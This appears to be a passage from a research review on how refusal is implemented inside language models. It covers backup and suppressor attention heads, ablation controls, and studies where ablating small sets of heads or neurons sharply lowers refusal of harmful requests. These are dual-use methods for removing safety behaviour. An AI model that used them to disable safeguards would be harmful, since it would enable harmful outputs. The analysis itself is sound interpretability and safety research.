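A researcher can weaken P in steps instead of removing it, and plot the margin at each step. In the toy circuits, halving P gives margins of 2 in circuit A and 2.5 in circuits B and C. The margin in circuit A falls from 3 to 2 as P drops from 4 to 3, then stays at 2 because the backup makes up for every further loss. In circuits B and C the margin falls in a straight line. To tell B and C apart, the researcher also has to measure the partner's contribution, which in circuit B goes from −3 to −1.5 to 0 as P goes from full strength to half to zero.

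The bend in circuit A comes from a backup that switches on at a threshold, and real backups may not do this. The conditional co-ablation study weakened the three name movers in GPT-2 small by a quarter at a time. At each step it measured how much the margin fell, on average, when one of the eight documented backups was also removed. The loss was 0.047 in the intact model, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. It grew by almost the same amount each time, with no sign of a threshold. Individual heads or prompts could still have thresholds that the averages hide, but the result fits the straight-line response that Ahmad and colleagues describe better than it fits a switch.

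A gradual backup is much harder to tell from a counterweight. Suppose the partner contributes s − 0.75P, where s is its contribution when P is gone, and the rest of the model contributes 2 − s. The margin is then

M = (2 − s) + P + (s − 0.75P) = 2 + 0.25P.

With P at 4, s = 0 gives the counterweight in circuit B, s = 3 gives a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model, and s = 2.5 gives the counterweight that crosses zero. Weakening or removing P has the same effect on the margin in all three cases, because s cancels out. Freezing the partner while removing P doesn't distinguish them either, because the margin is −1 whatever s is. The margin depends on s only when the researcher removes the partner, which leaves 6 − s with P present and 2 − s with P gone.

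On this account, backups and counterweights differ in degree. A researcher can use graded doses to find out whether the response is gradual and how steep it is, but still needs to remove both P and its partner to find out how much refusal depends on the partner when P is gone. For a single component, s corresponds to what Ahmad and colleagues call its own contribution.

Experiments that vary the dose need their own controls. On the indirect object task, Ahmad and colleagues included ten heads in layers before the name movers, which cannot respond to changes in them. None of the ten passed the test for a response. But when the researchers refitted the lines without the measurements from the intact model, one of the ten passed, and two later heads that had passed before now failed. The effects are so small that the result for a single head can depend on one dose.

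The test also has to vary the whole signal. In the models where two neurons carried the signal, later components changed less when the researchers controlled only one neuron than when they controlled both, because the other neuron still supplied part of the signal. If two heads gate refusal together, varying only one might produce a weak response in the amplifiers and lead researchers to conclude that neither head matters much.

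### Testing every subset

If there are only a few candidates, a researcher can test every combination instead of guessing which belong together. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 MLP neurons, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models were small (0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters), and Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale.

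In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities. Zero-ablating 12 selected neurons lowered the margin of the right answer by 27 per cent, whereas ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the selected neurons were almost perfectly additive and carried over to new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the group matters for answering questions about capitals.

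Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zero ablation had removed a constant that the model relied on, and Yavuz's tests gave no evidence that the neurons carried anything specific to the question. A supposed refusal neuron could likewise pass a random-neuron control just because zero ablation removes a constant.

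In another experiment, three models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The final answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the question that asks only for the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of random neurons never did. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the final answer's margin over the intermediate one, by about half as much. Part of the effect was therefore general disruption, so an interchange test for refusal also needs a control that uses activations from an unrelated prompt.

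Changing the preferred answer rarely required the whole group. In the *Lion King* example, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. This was more common when the original margin was small, occurring in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and 4 of 13 above it, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

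If one group of neurons were a good backup for the other, disrupting either alone would leave the answer in place, and only disrupting both would change it. In Yavuz's experiment, disrupting either group alone changed the answer, so finding two such subsets is not evidence that one backs up the other. We would expect this result if many neurons contribute separately and the answer has only a small lead over the alternatives.

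Subtracting the separate losses from the joint loss gives the interaction between two components, but a positive interaction can come from either a backup or a counterweight. In circuit A, the loss is 1 from removing P, 0 from removing its partner and 4 from removing both, so the interaction is 3. In circuit B, the corresponding losses are 1, −3 and 1, and the interaction is again 3. The researcher has to look at the separate losses to tell a backup from a counterweight. Testing every subset provides all of these numbers, but only for components already in the group. Yavuz selected neurons partly by measuring their effects one at a time and partly by estimating those effects from gradients in the intact model, and a dormant backup would score low on both measures.

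### Gradients and optimal ablation

Gradient methods can score every component in a few passes, but they extrapolate from a tiny change, so they can be quite wrong when later components respond only to a large one. In circuit A, a tiny change in P leaves the backup at zero, so the estimated loss from removing P is 4, while the true loss is 1. This error is useful because 4 is P's full contribution. If the backup responds gradually, the estimate is only 1, not the full contribution.

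AtP\*, an adjusted gradient method, addresses a different error, in which a component's direct and indirect effects cancel. It repeats the calculation, blocking the gradient through one layer each time, then combines the sizes of the results. In circuit B, blocking the route through the counterweight raises the estimate for P from 1 to 4. This helps find components that a counterweight hides, but a dormant backup still has almost no gradient in the intact model. On the GPT-2 backups, AtP\* had an AUC of 0.665, little better than the basic gradient method's 0.650.

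In the conditional co-ablation experiments, taking the difference between runs with and without the name movers greatly improved both methods. The basic method rose to 0.911 and the adjusted one to 0.938, almost as high as the 0.941 from real ablations. Comparing the two states of the model seems to matter much more than how the effects are measured within each state.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* studies optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's loss lowest. This reduces the damage from a badly chosen replacement, and would probably have made Yavuz's capital-city neurons look unimportant from the start. But later components can still respond to the missing signal, so a small effect under optimal ablation doesn't show whether the component has a backup.

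### Order and cost

It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest runs. Removing the supposed gate by swapping in its activation from a matched harmless prompt takes one extra run per prompt. Repeating this with the normalisation frozen takes another, as does inserting the gate's original activation into a run on the harmless prompt. If insertion has a large effect and removal a small one, it is reasonable to suspect a backup. For a head that contributes almost nothing directly, path patching to its suspected amplifiers is also worth doing at this stage, because it tests whether the head influences them.

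The next step is to search for a partner. The basic gradient method takes one forward and one backward pass in each state of the model, so computing the difference between the two states is practical on a large model. A full co-ablation scan needs about two runs per candidate, or roughly 2,300 runs over the prompts for the heads in Qwen3-8B. With 48 prompts on a single graphics processor, the developers' scan took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and about six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. These times are for scoring logits. Generating whole responses and checking them for refusals would take much longer, so that is better saved for the final candidates.

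Each leading candidate then needs three more measurements: removing it alone, removing it together with the supposed gate, and freezing it while the gate is gone. The control is to repeat these measurements on random components whose removal does similar damage. Testing graded doses multiplies the number of measurements, so it is worthwhile only for the few components that pass. Testing all subsets should come last, because each added component doubles the number of subsets. Twelve components have 4,096 subsets, and twenty have more than a million.

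## What does ablation show about components said to suppress an output?

Suppressors make ablation results harder to interpret in two ways. When a researcher removes the components that a suppressor opposes, the suppressor's own output moves towards zero, which is easy to mistake for help from a backup component. Removing the suppressor may bring back the output it suppressed, but only if something else promotes that output and no other component suppresses it. The best evidence on both points comes from one attention head in GPT-2 small. Researchers have also described several kinds of suppression that act on refusal, but the evidence for these is weaker.

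### A head that suppresses copies

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the right name in the indirect object task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain what this head does on ordinary text as well as on that task. In one of their examples, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", although the right continuation is "war". Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next word.

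In what McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression, an attention head lowers a token's score only when an earlier component predicts that the token will be repeated from the text. It does so whether or not the prediction is right. In the indirect object task, the predicted repeat is the right name, so the head seems to favour the wrong answer.

McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to calculate what the head would add to the logits if it attended to a single token. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated which token the head would match most strongly if the residual stream held a clean prediction of one token. In 95.7 per cent of cases, it was the predicted token. On real text, they sampled from the 5 per cent of completions where the head helped the model most, and 80 per cent of the sample fitted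 the description of copy suppression.

To find out how much of the head's effect this explains, they designed an ablation that leaves only copy suppression in place. At each position, it keeps the head's output from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next. From that output it keeps only the part that lowers the token's own score, and it replaces the rest with an average. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. If D is the average divergence, the share explained is

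1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's whole direct effect removed) = 76.9 per cent.

The share of head 10.7's effect that the ablation preserves depends on the measure. If the measure is the change in the model's prediction error instead of KL divergence, the share is 82 per cent when improvements and deteriorations can cancel out and 45 per cent when they can't. The same ablation preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a fairly high share does not by itself identify a copy suppressor. However, head 10.7 had the highest share, and the calculations from the weights also support the account that it is a copy suppressor.

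### Released suppression in the name task

McDougall and colleagues then ablated the name movers and compared each later head's direct effect before and after. A head's share of the repair is the rise in its direct effect divided by the total rise across all later heads. Head 10.7 and the other main suppressor, head 11.10, together accounted for 39 per cent of the repair.

The suppressors' attention explains most of this. In the intact model, they attend more to the right name than to the other. McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input that the suppressors receive from the name movers, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The preference almost disappeared, and the average difference in attention weight between the two names was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

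Judging by the weights, the name movers' output makes backup heads attend less to the name being copied and suppressors attend more. Without the name movers, the backups therefore attend more to the right name and copy it, while the suppressors attend less to it and stop lowering its score. Both changes raise the name's score.

An example with invented numbers shows how similar the two can look. A promoter adds 4 to an output's score. Two suppressors, in different later layers, then each subtract half of the score built up so far.

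| Intervention | Promoter | Earlier suppressor | Later suppressor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Remove the promoter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the earlier suppressor | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Remove the later suppressor | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove both suppressors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing the promoter takes away 4, but the final score falls by only 1 because the suppressors' contributions rise by 2 and 1. A researcher who ranked later components by how much their contributions rose would list both suppressors as backups, although neither ever supported the output. The researcher could tell that they are suppressors from their contributions in the intact model, which are both negative. A component whose contribution goes from below zero to well above it would be harder to classify, as some of the counterweights described earlier are.

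Unlike the suppressors in this example, real heads do not respond only to the output's score. McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into the part that raises the correct name's score and the part that does not. The second part had slightly more influence on head 10.7's preference for that name. For most backup heads, removing the first part made little difference. The logits alone therefore poorly predict which later heads will respond to an ablation, or by how much.

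### Removing the suppressor itself

Suppose that in the same example the model produces the output only when its score is above 3. Removing either suppressor raises the score from 1 to 2, so the output stays absent, and a researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither suppresses anything. Removing both raises the score to 4, and the output appears. But if there were no promoter, the score would be 0 even with both suppressors removed. So when an output stays absent after a suppressor is removed, the reason may be another suppressor or the lack of a promoter.

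Measuring the score helps distinguish these cases. The earlier suppressor has a direct effect of −2, but removing it raises the score by only 1, so a later component must have restored half of the opposition. This is self-repair, although it works against the output. If nothing promoted the output, this kind of suppressor would have no direct effect.

Some evidence from GPT-2 small suggests that one suppressor can stand in for another. When head 10.7 has already lowered a token's score, head 11.10 should have less left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by ablating 10.7's influence on later components while keeping its direct effect on the logits. Head 11.10 should then suppress the token as if 10.7 had done nothing, so the two together should suppress it too much. The model's average prediction error did rise, but only by about half as much when they left the connection from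 10.7 to 11.10 intact.

The result is only suggestive because the KL divergence was nearly the same in both conditions, which surprised McDougall and colleagues. The dose experiment by Ahmad and colleagues suggests the same conclusion, since head 11.10 responded clearly to the name movers only after the researchers also controlled head 10.7.

If the output reappears after the removal, something must have been promoting it, and the removed component must have been working against it in some way. The component may still have been one of several that did so, and it may have no special connection with that output. Head 10.7 suppresses names in one task, and someone who had studied only that task could reasonably have called it a name suppressor, but it also suppresses "love" after "All's fair in love and".

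It can also be unclear whether a component lowers one output or raises a competing one. If a model must either refuse or answer, a head that adds 2 to the score for answering changes the margin between the two scores as much as a head that subtracts 2 from the score for refusing. Removing either head makes refusal more likely.

### Heads that lower a refusal score

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a probe to estimate from the residual stream how likely a model was to refuse, and applied it at each position. In several models that often comply with harmful requests, the estimate rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the few fixed tokens that close the chain of thought. Safer models showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues concluded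 that the less safe models recognise harmful requests and intend to refuse, but something suppresses the intention just before the answer.

To find the source, Yin and colleagues took each attention head's output at the closing tokens and calculated how much it alone would raise or lower the probe's score. A small fraction of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, lowered it strongly. They call these refusal suppression heads. Because the calculation measures only each head's direct effect on the score, it would miss a head that prevented refusal by suppressing a later component that amplifies the refusal signal.

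They then set the outputs of the strongest suppressors to zero. Ablating 10 per cent of heads more than doubled the probe's score. Ablating 3 per cent brought the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response) below 10 per cent. Without intervention, the rates for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were between 19 and 38 per cent on the two sets of prompts. The paper is not entirely clear about what the percentages of heads refer to, but they are probably shares of all the heads in a model. In an eight-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads, 3 per cent is a sizeable group of about 30 heads.

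Yin and colleagues mention self-repair as a limitation of ablation, but they did not test for it. Self-repair is unlikely to have produced their main result, because it usually makes effects look smaller. But it does limit what we can conclude from the number of heads. Even if ablating 30 heads is enough to change the behaviour, other heads may suppress refusal more strongly once those 30 are gone, or matter only then.

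General damage to the model is a more serious concern. The attack success rate counts harmful responses, and Yin and colleagues treat every other response to a harmful prompt as a refusal, so a model that wrote nonsense would score as safe. To reduce this risk, they rescaled the outputs after each ablation, and they ablated fewer heads when generating text because removing many can make generation collapse. But they report no comparison with random heads and no check that the ablated models still answered harmless questions normally, either of which would make the result much easier to interpret.

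The evidence for a suppressed intention also depends on the probe. Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect that a request is harmful. They also trained it on activations from the end of the chain of thought but applied it to earlier positions, where a high score might mean something else. The level part of the curve might therefore show only that the model had detected that the request was harmful, not that it was about to refuse.

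A head with a negative score may not be specialised for refusal either. Opposition to the leading prediction seems to be common. Ahmad and colleagues cite Oskin's analysis of 18 models, in which the contributions opposing the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those supporting it. Some refusal suppression heads may therefore oppose whatever prediction is leading, including refusal. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that the drop occurs on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, where there is no refusal to oppose.

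The heads could just as well be promoting an answer. When Yin and colleagues cut the chain of thought short and made the model respond immediately, the drop shrank and the model refused more often. This may be because the reasoning contains material for an answer and the heads carry it forward. A researcher could test both ideas by measuring how the same heads affect other strongly predicted tokens, and by tracking refusing and answering tokens separately.

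### Multiple-choice letters and refusal

Language models often answer a multiple-choice question on a dangerous subject even though they would refuse the same question without the options. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues looked for the cause in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, 2026). They rewrote questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so that they also made sense without options.

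They measured refusal by the probability that the response begins with a typical refusal opening, which for Llama is the word "I". This works well for open questions, where 99.5 per cent of Llama's refusals began with "I" and only 1.7 per cent of its other responses did. They ranked attention heads by how much each directly raised the scores of the letters A to D, then ablated the top ten on questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form.

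The probability of the right letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.64, while the probability of "I" rose from about 0.007 to about 0.05. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little, so the effect is specific to the heads that drive the letter. Epifantsev and colleagues take the effect as causal evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal.

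The probabilities support a weaker conclusion. They must add up to one, so when the letters lose probability, other tokens gain it even if their own logits stay the same. Suppose the four letters together had 97 per cent of the probability before the ablation, and the ablation lowered each letter's logit by about 2.1 without affecting any other token. The right letter would then fall from 0.77 to about 0.64, and "I" would rise from just over 0.007 to about 0.05, which matches the reported changes. The heads may have affected refusal only by raising the letters' logits, which is what Epifantsev and colleagues selected them for. Comparing the logit of "I" before and after the ablation would show whether it had risen as well as the probability.

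The heads are in layers 24 to 31, near the end of the model, whereas the refusal signal for open questions builds up between layers 11 and 25. Epifantsev and colleagues compared the two formats at layer 11 using the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream along which activations differ between refused and answered requests. Similarity to this direction was between 0.11 and 0.12 for open questions that Llama usually refused, but less than 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Most of the refusal signal was therefore already missing at layer 11, and the later heads cannot have removed it, because information does not flow back to earlier layers at the same position. These heads may strengthen the answer letter after something else has kept refusal from forming.

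The instruction to reply with a single letter is a better candidate for that cause. When the options were listed without this instruction, the probability of "I" was about 0.5 on questions that Llama usually refused. Adding the instruction to either the system prompt or the user's message reduced it to about 0.05. A sentence that only described the task as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The ablation had a much smaller effect, raising the probability of "I" only to 0.05, the level that the intact model reached under these other wordings of the instruction. The right letter remained far more likely.

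For Qwen3-8B, the paper's main text describes a smaller return of refusal, but the limitations section and appendix state that refusal did not return. The probability of the right letter also changed much less than in Llama. Other heads may have compensated by supplying the letter after the top ten were removed. Alternatively, the letter may have had such a large lead that removing those heads hardly affected its probability.

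Qwen may also have had little refusal for ablation to release. It refused about 1.3 per cent of the open questions across all runs, compared with about 10 per cent for Llama. Epifantsev and colleagues did not test for compensation in either model. Comparing the fall in the letter's logit with the ten heads' combined direct effect would show whether later components had restored part of the loss.

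### A default of not answering

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a March 2025 post from Anthropic, describes a form of suppression that concerns missing knowledge rather than harmful requests. It reports that Claude declines to speculate by default and answers a question only when something inhibits this default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes the researchers' explanation that a question about something the model has learned about activates a group of features, which inhibit the circuit that would otherwise produce a reply such as "I can't answer that". If the features respond to a familiar name when the model lacks the particular fact, the model may invent an answer.

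IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude at first declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, but that researchers overrode the refusal by injecting signals of familiarity into the model. This is a test of sufficiency, similar to inserting an activation in an interchange experiment, and it shows that a familiarity signal can stop the model from declining. It does not test for compensation, because it adds a signal that suppresses refusal and removes nothing.

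Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found comparable directions for known and unknown entities in other models. Steering along these directions could make a model decline questions about known entities, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have declined. This is useful support because the effect works both ways. But steering can push a model further than its own features do, and it does not show whether other features would keep the model answering if the usual ones were absent.

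A researcher could test this by removing the known-entity features on a question about a famous person. If the model then declined to answer, the features must have been suppressing its default of declining. If it still answered, other features might also suppress the default, or the default might be weaker than the account assumes. There could well be several candidates to remove, since a follow-up study, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found shared entity features across layers 4 to 10, including 17 in layer 10.

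These features also differ from head 10.7 in what activates them. Head 10.7 responds to the prediction it opposes, so it suppresses less when that prediction disappears. In Anthropic's account, known-entity features respond to the name in the question and act on the circuit that produces the refusal. Ablating that circuit should leave the features active, so they would not look like backups. They might also contribute almost nothing directly to the score of a refusal, in which case Yin and colleagues' ranking would miss them. They fit the definition of a gate better than head 10.7 does because their state determines whether later components produce a refusal, although their effect is to prevent one.

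## Does a single attention head or neuron group gate refusal?

No study has yet shown both that a single head or group of neurons starts refusal and that nothing else in the model could do the same job. Frank's study comes closest to testing this, because it measures effects on later heads as well as on the model's responses. Changing just one attention head made Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, answer most of the harmful requests in one set of tests. But the head with the most detailed evidence for acting as a refusal gate, L17.H17 in Qwen3-8B, has only small measured effects.

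### A head that starts a cascade

In an earlier study of four models, Frank trained probes to tell from the middle layers whether a question was politically sensitive in China. The probes were at least 93.8 per cent accurate in every model, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote propaganda in 94 per cent of its responses, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88 per cent. Detecting a sensitive topic therefore doesn't determine how a model responds, and Frank went on to look for the components that turn detection into refusal. In his account, a gate head in the middle layers reads the detected content and triggers the amplifiers.

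He combined four methods to find these heads in Qwen3-8B.

| Method | What it tests | Result for L17.H17 |
|---|---|---|
| Output attribution | How much the head directly favours refusing over answering | Less than 1 per cent of the total, 292nd of 1,152 heads |
| Directional intervention | Whether the answer to a matched harmless prompt becomes likelier when the head carries less of the sensitive-content signal | Sixth of the heads tested, closing 1.8 per cent of the gap between the prompts |
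| Activation interchange | Whether swapping the head's activation between the two prompts changes how likely that answer is | Necessity 1.13 per cent, sufficiency 0.34 per cent, the strongest combination among ten heads |
| Knockout | Whether later heads favour refusal less once the head is gone | Five of six later heads weakened |

The interchange result is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results 10,000 times and never got a combined effect as large. However, the interchange result only shows that L17.H17 is the best of the ten candidates.

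Interchange also measures refusal only indirectly, by how likely the model is to give, after the sensitive prompt, the answer it gave to the harmless one. One pair of prompts consists of a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and a question about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. An answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen Square whether or not the model refuses, so a head that only carried the topic could also score on both necessity and sufficiency. This is a particular concern for Qwen3-8B, which refused few of the political prompts. An automated count found nine refusals in 120 responses, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. In a separate run, one human rater marked 22 of the 120 responses as refusals and another marked 44.

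The knockout test avoids this problem because it measures how much each later head favours refusal words over answering words. It shows that L17.H17 has a real but modest influence on those heads. In a check on 20 prompt pairs, removing L17.H17 weakened them by 10.51 per cent on average. Removing ten random heads at similar depths, one at a time, weakened them by 3.91 per cent, and the most influential of the ten weakened them by 7.66 per cent when removed. Roughly nine tenths of what the later heads contributed therefore either never depended on L17.H17 or came back after its removal. Even "trigger", Frank's word for the gate, seems strong, because most of the cascade remains when the head is removed.

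MLP layers may supply some of the rest. Swapping the activations of the most influential MLP layers had an effect of 5.2 to 8.7 on a measure of the sensitive-content signal inside Qwen3-8B, compared with about 2 for L17.H17.

The other two models that Frank analysed with all four methods have a similar arrangement in different places. In Phi-4-mini, the gate candidate L13.H7 has a sufficiency of 3.31 per cent, almost equal to its necessity, and removing it weakened three of five later heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the gate candidate L13.H2 has a sufficiency of 8.45 per cent and a necessity of 1.34 per cent, and removing it weakened two of three later heads.

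### From internal effects to responses

To see whether these internal effects change what a model writes, Frank had Phi-4-mini respond to 120 safety prompts under six conditions. Human raters judged 33 responses from each condition without knowing which condition each one came from. Two raters agreed on 194 of the 198 responses, and a third settled the rest.

| Heads changed | Refusals out of 33 | Change in percentage points (95 per cent interval) |
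|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | |
| L13.H7 alone | 32 | −3.0 (−15.3 to +7.7) |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 | −9.1 (−23.6 to +2.9) |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 | −9.1 (−23.6 to +2.9) |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 | −75.8 (−87.2 to −56.0) |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 | −57.6 (−72.8 to −37.8) |

The ten-head result is very unlikely to be a sampling accident. Raters judged responses to 15 prompts in both the intact and ten-head conditions. Eleven responses changed from refusal to non-refusal, and none changed the other way. But the experiment had no condition with ten random heads, so it can't show how much of the drop is specific to the chosen ones. Raters recorded only whether the model refused, so a garbled response would presumably have counted as a non-refusal.

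The single-head result of 32 out of 33 comes from so few responses that the refusal rate could have fallen by up to 15 percentage points. In an earlier automated count, all 30 responses were refusals both with and without L13.H7, which makes a large effect less likely. In Gemma-2-2B, even intervening on whole groups of heads lowered the automated count only from 30 to 29. The human-scored test didn't include L17.H17 in Qwen3-8B, so there is no comparable evidence on whether that head affects refusals.

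### Four readings of 32 out of 33

Phi-4-mini kept refusing after L13.H7 was removed, which is unexpected if the head is a gate. Later components may have compensated for the loss. Control may be spread over many heads, so that losing one makes little difference even without compensation. Removing the head may have weakened the tendency to refuse without stopping many refusals. Or the head may matter little to the output. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions about the refusal margin.

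| Explanation | Refusal margin after removing the head | Removing other heads as well |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Falls by less than the head contributed in the intact model | Costs more than the separate losses added together |
| Spread control | Falls by the head's full but small share | Costs about as much as the separate losses added together |
| Hidden loss | Falls clearly, but rarely below zero | Stops refusals once the combined loss exceeds the margin |
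| Minor head | Hardly changes, even on requests the model only just refuses | Costs about the same whether or not the group includes this head |

Frank's knockout tests measure only part of the compensation. In each of the three models, one of the later heads he tested contributed more to refusal after the gate candidate was knocked out. In Phi-4-mini this was L16.H13, the top amplifier, whose contribution rose by 0.060. The contributions of three other heads fell by a total of 0.596, so the rise offset about a tenth of their loss. The same calculation gives about 31 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 23 per cent for Gemma-2-2B.

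These shares cover only a handful of heads and no MLP layers, so the total could be much higher or lower. Rescaling by the final normalisation may also account for part of the changes. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the gate candidate shifted the measured contributions of two earlier heads by up to 0.001, even though this cannot change their outputs. The later head's contribution rose by only about three times that amount.

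Phi-4-mini would be a good model for measuring compensation because its head L13.H7, unlike L17.H17 in Qwen3-8B, has a substantial direct effect. L13.H7 directly adds about 0.74 to the margin for refusing over answering, roughly half as much as the top amplifier. If removing it lowered the margin by much less than 0.74, later components must have made up the difference. Frank reports the changes in selected heads but not the change in the margin.

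If many heads made small, separate contributions to refusal, we would expect the contrast between 32 and 8 refusals, so the large drop after the ten-head intervention can be explained without compensation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refusal margin is 5 and ten heads each contribute 0.6 to it. Removing one head leaves a margin of 4.4 and the model still refuses, but removing all ten leaves −1 and it stops refusing.

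Compensation could produce the same contrast, so the useful comparison is between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses. Frank reports that ten heads across five layers together had 3.31 times the interchange necessity of the gate head alone. Without separate values for the other nine heads, we can't tell whether the joint value exceeds the sum of the separate ones. He also found one group of heads that pushes towards refusal and another that pushes away from it. This might explain why changing 26 heads had less effect than changing ten, if the 26 included heads that opposed refusal.

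The intact model refused all 33 prompts, so it may have refused many of them by a wide margin. The interchange test found a small effect for L13.H7. A loss of that size could go unnoticed, because it would rarely turn a firm refusal into an answer.

A further experiment suggests the head can matter more when the rest of the model isn't already producing a refusal. Frank gave Phi-4-mini encoded versions of the requests, none of which it refused. When he inserted L13.H7's activation from the ordinary version of each request, an automated count found refusals in 58 of 120 responses. No human checked this count, and the inserted activation may have carried information about the request itself as well as a signal to refuse. Still, the small effect of removing the head and the large effect of inserting its activation are consistent with both a hidden loss and a backup.

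If the automated count is roughly right, the same experiment makes it hard to dismiss L13.H7 as irrelevant, though the head may still contribute little on ordinary requests. It is harder to rule out that L17.H17 in Qwen3-8B is irrelevant, because the corresponding insertion produced no refusals in 120 responses. That isn't strong evidence against the head, since the same automated count found only nine refusals when the prompts were in ordinary form.

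The evidence from Phi-4-mini best fits the explanation that many heads share control of refusal and that the margins are too wide for removing one head to have a visible effect. Compensation may also contribute, but the partial measurement suggests that, among the tested heads, the losses outweighed the gains. To settle the question, a researcher would have to measure the refusal margin for each prompt with L13.H7 removed, once with later components free to respond and once with them frozen. Including requests that the model only just refuses would show whether the head can ever decide the outcome.

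### Weaker effects in larger models

Frank also compared four pairs of smaller and larger models, each pair from the same generation. In every pair, the strongest effect of intervening on a single head's sensitive-content signal was weaker in the larger model. The figures below give the per-token change in the log-likelihood of the harmless answer for that intervention, and the necessity of the best interchange candidate.

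| Smaller and larger model | Strongest directional effect | Interchange necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 and 0.129 | 8.4 and 1.9 per cent |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 and 0.105 | 1.1 and 3.2 per cent |
| Phi-4-mini and Phi-4 (14B) | 1.422 and 0.083 | 3.4 and 2.6 per cent |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 and 0.016 | 2.4 and 1.3 per cent |

The decline is less regular than it appears in the first column of figures. Interchange necessity rose in Qwen3, and Llama-3.3-70B, which is not in these pairs, had a directional effect of 0.382, more than several much smaller models. The directional intervention is also much stronger than a removal, because it reverses the chosen part of the head's signal at four times its normal size. Its effect may therefore reflect how a model reacts to an extreme signal more than what the head normally contributes.

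Compensation doesn't obviously explain the weaker effects, since Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models compensated less for lost heads, although on a very different task. Control of refusal may be spread over more heads in larger models, or the method may be worse at finding the right ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, two screens selected different heads, with necessities of 1.3 and 2.0 per cent.

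The position of some candidates is another reason for doubt. In Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, the candidate head is in the last layer, so it has no later heads to trigger and can't be a gate in the sense of starting a cascade. Frank presents the heads in these nine additional models only as candidates and did not run the knockout test on them.

### Small removals with large effects

Other studies report much larger effects from changing a small part of a model. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, changed one head at a time, choosing the head separately for each harmful request. The share of requests answered rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7b. In Llama-2-7b-chat, changing the same head for every request in a set worked almost as well, raising the share by 0.63 on one set and 0.58 on another.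 When they changed each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn, most changes made almost no difference.

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, make a similar claim about MLP neurons. They selected the 0.1 per cent whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and describe them as a "sparse, targetable refusal gate". Switching these neurons off lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 87 to 2 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 86 to 18 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. The rate fell by more than half in six of the eight models, although the paper's headline claim is that it did so in all of them. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B, where it fell from 90 to 58 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B, where it fell from 84 to 47. The groups are small relative to the models, but 0.1 per cent is still more than a hundred neurons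 in the smallest one.

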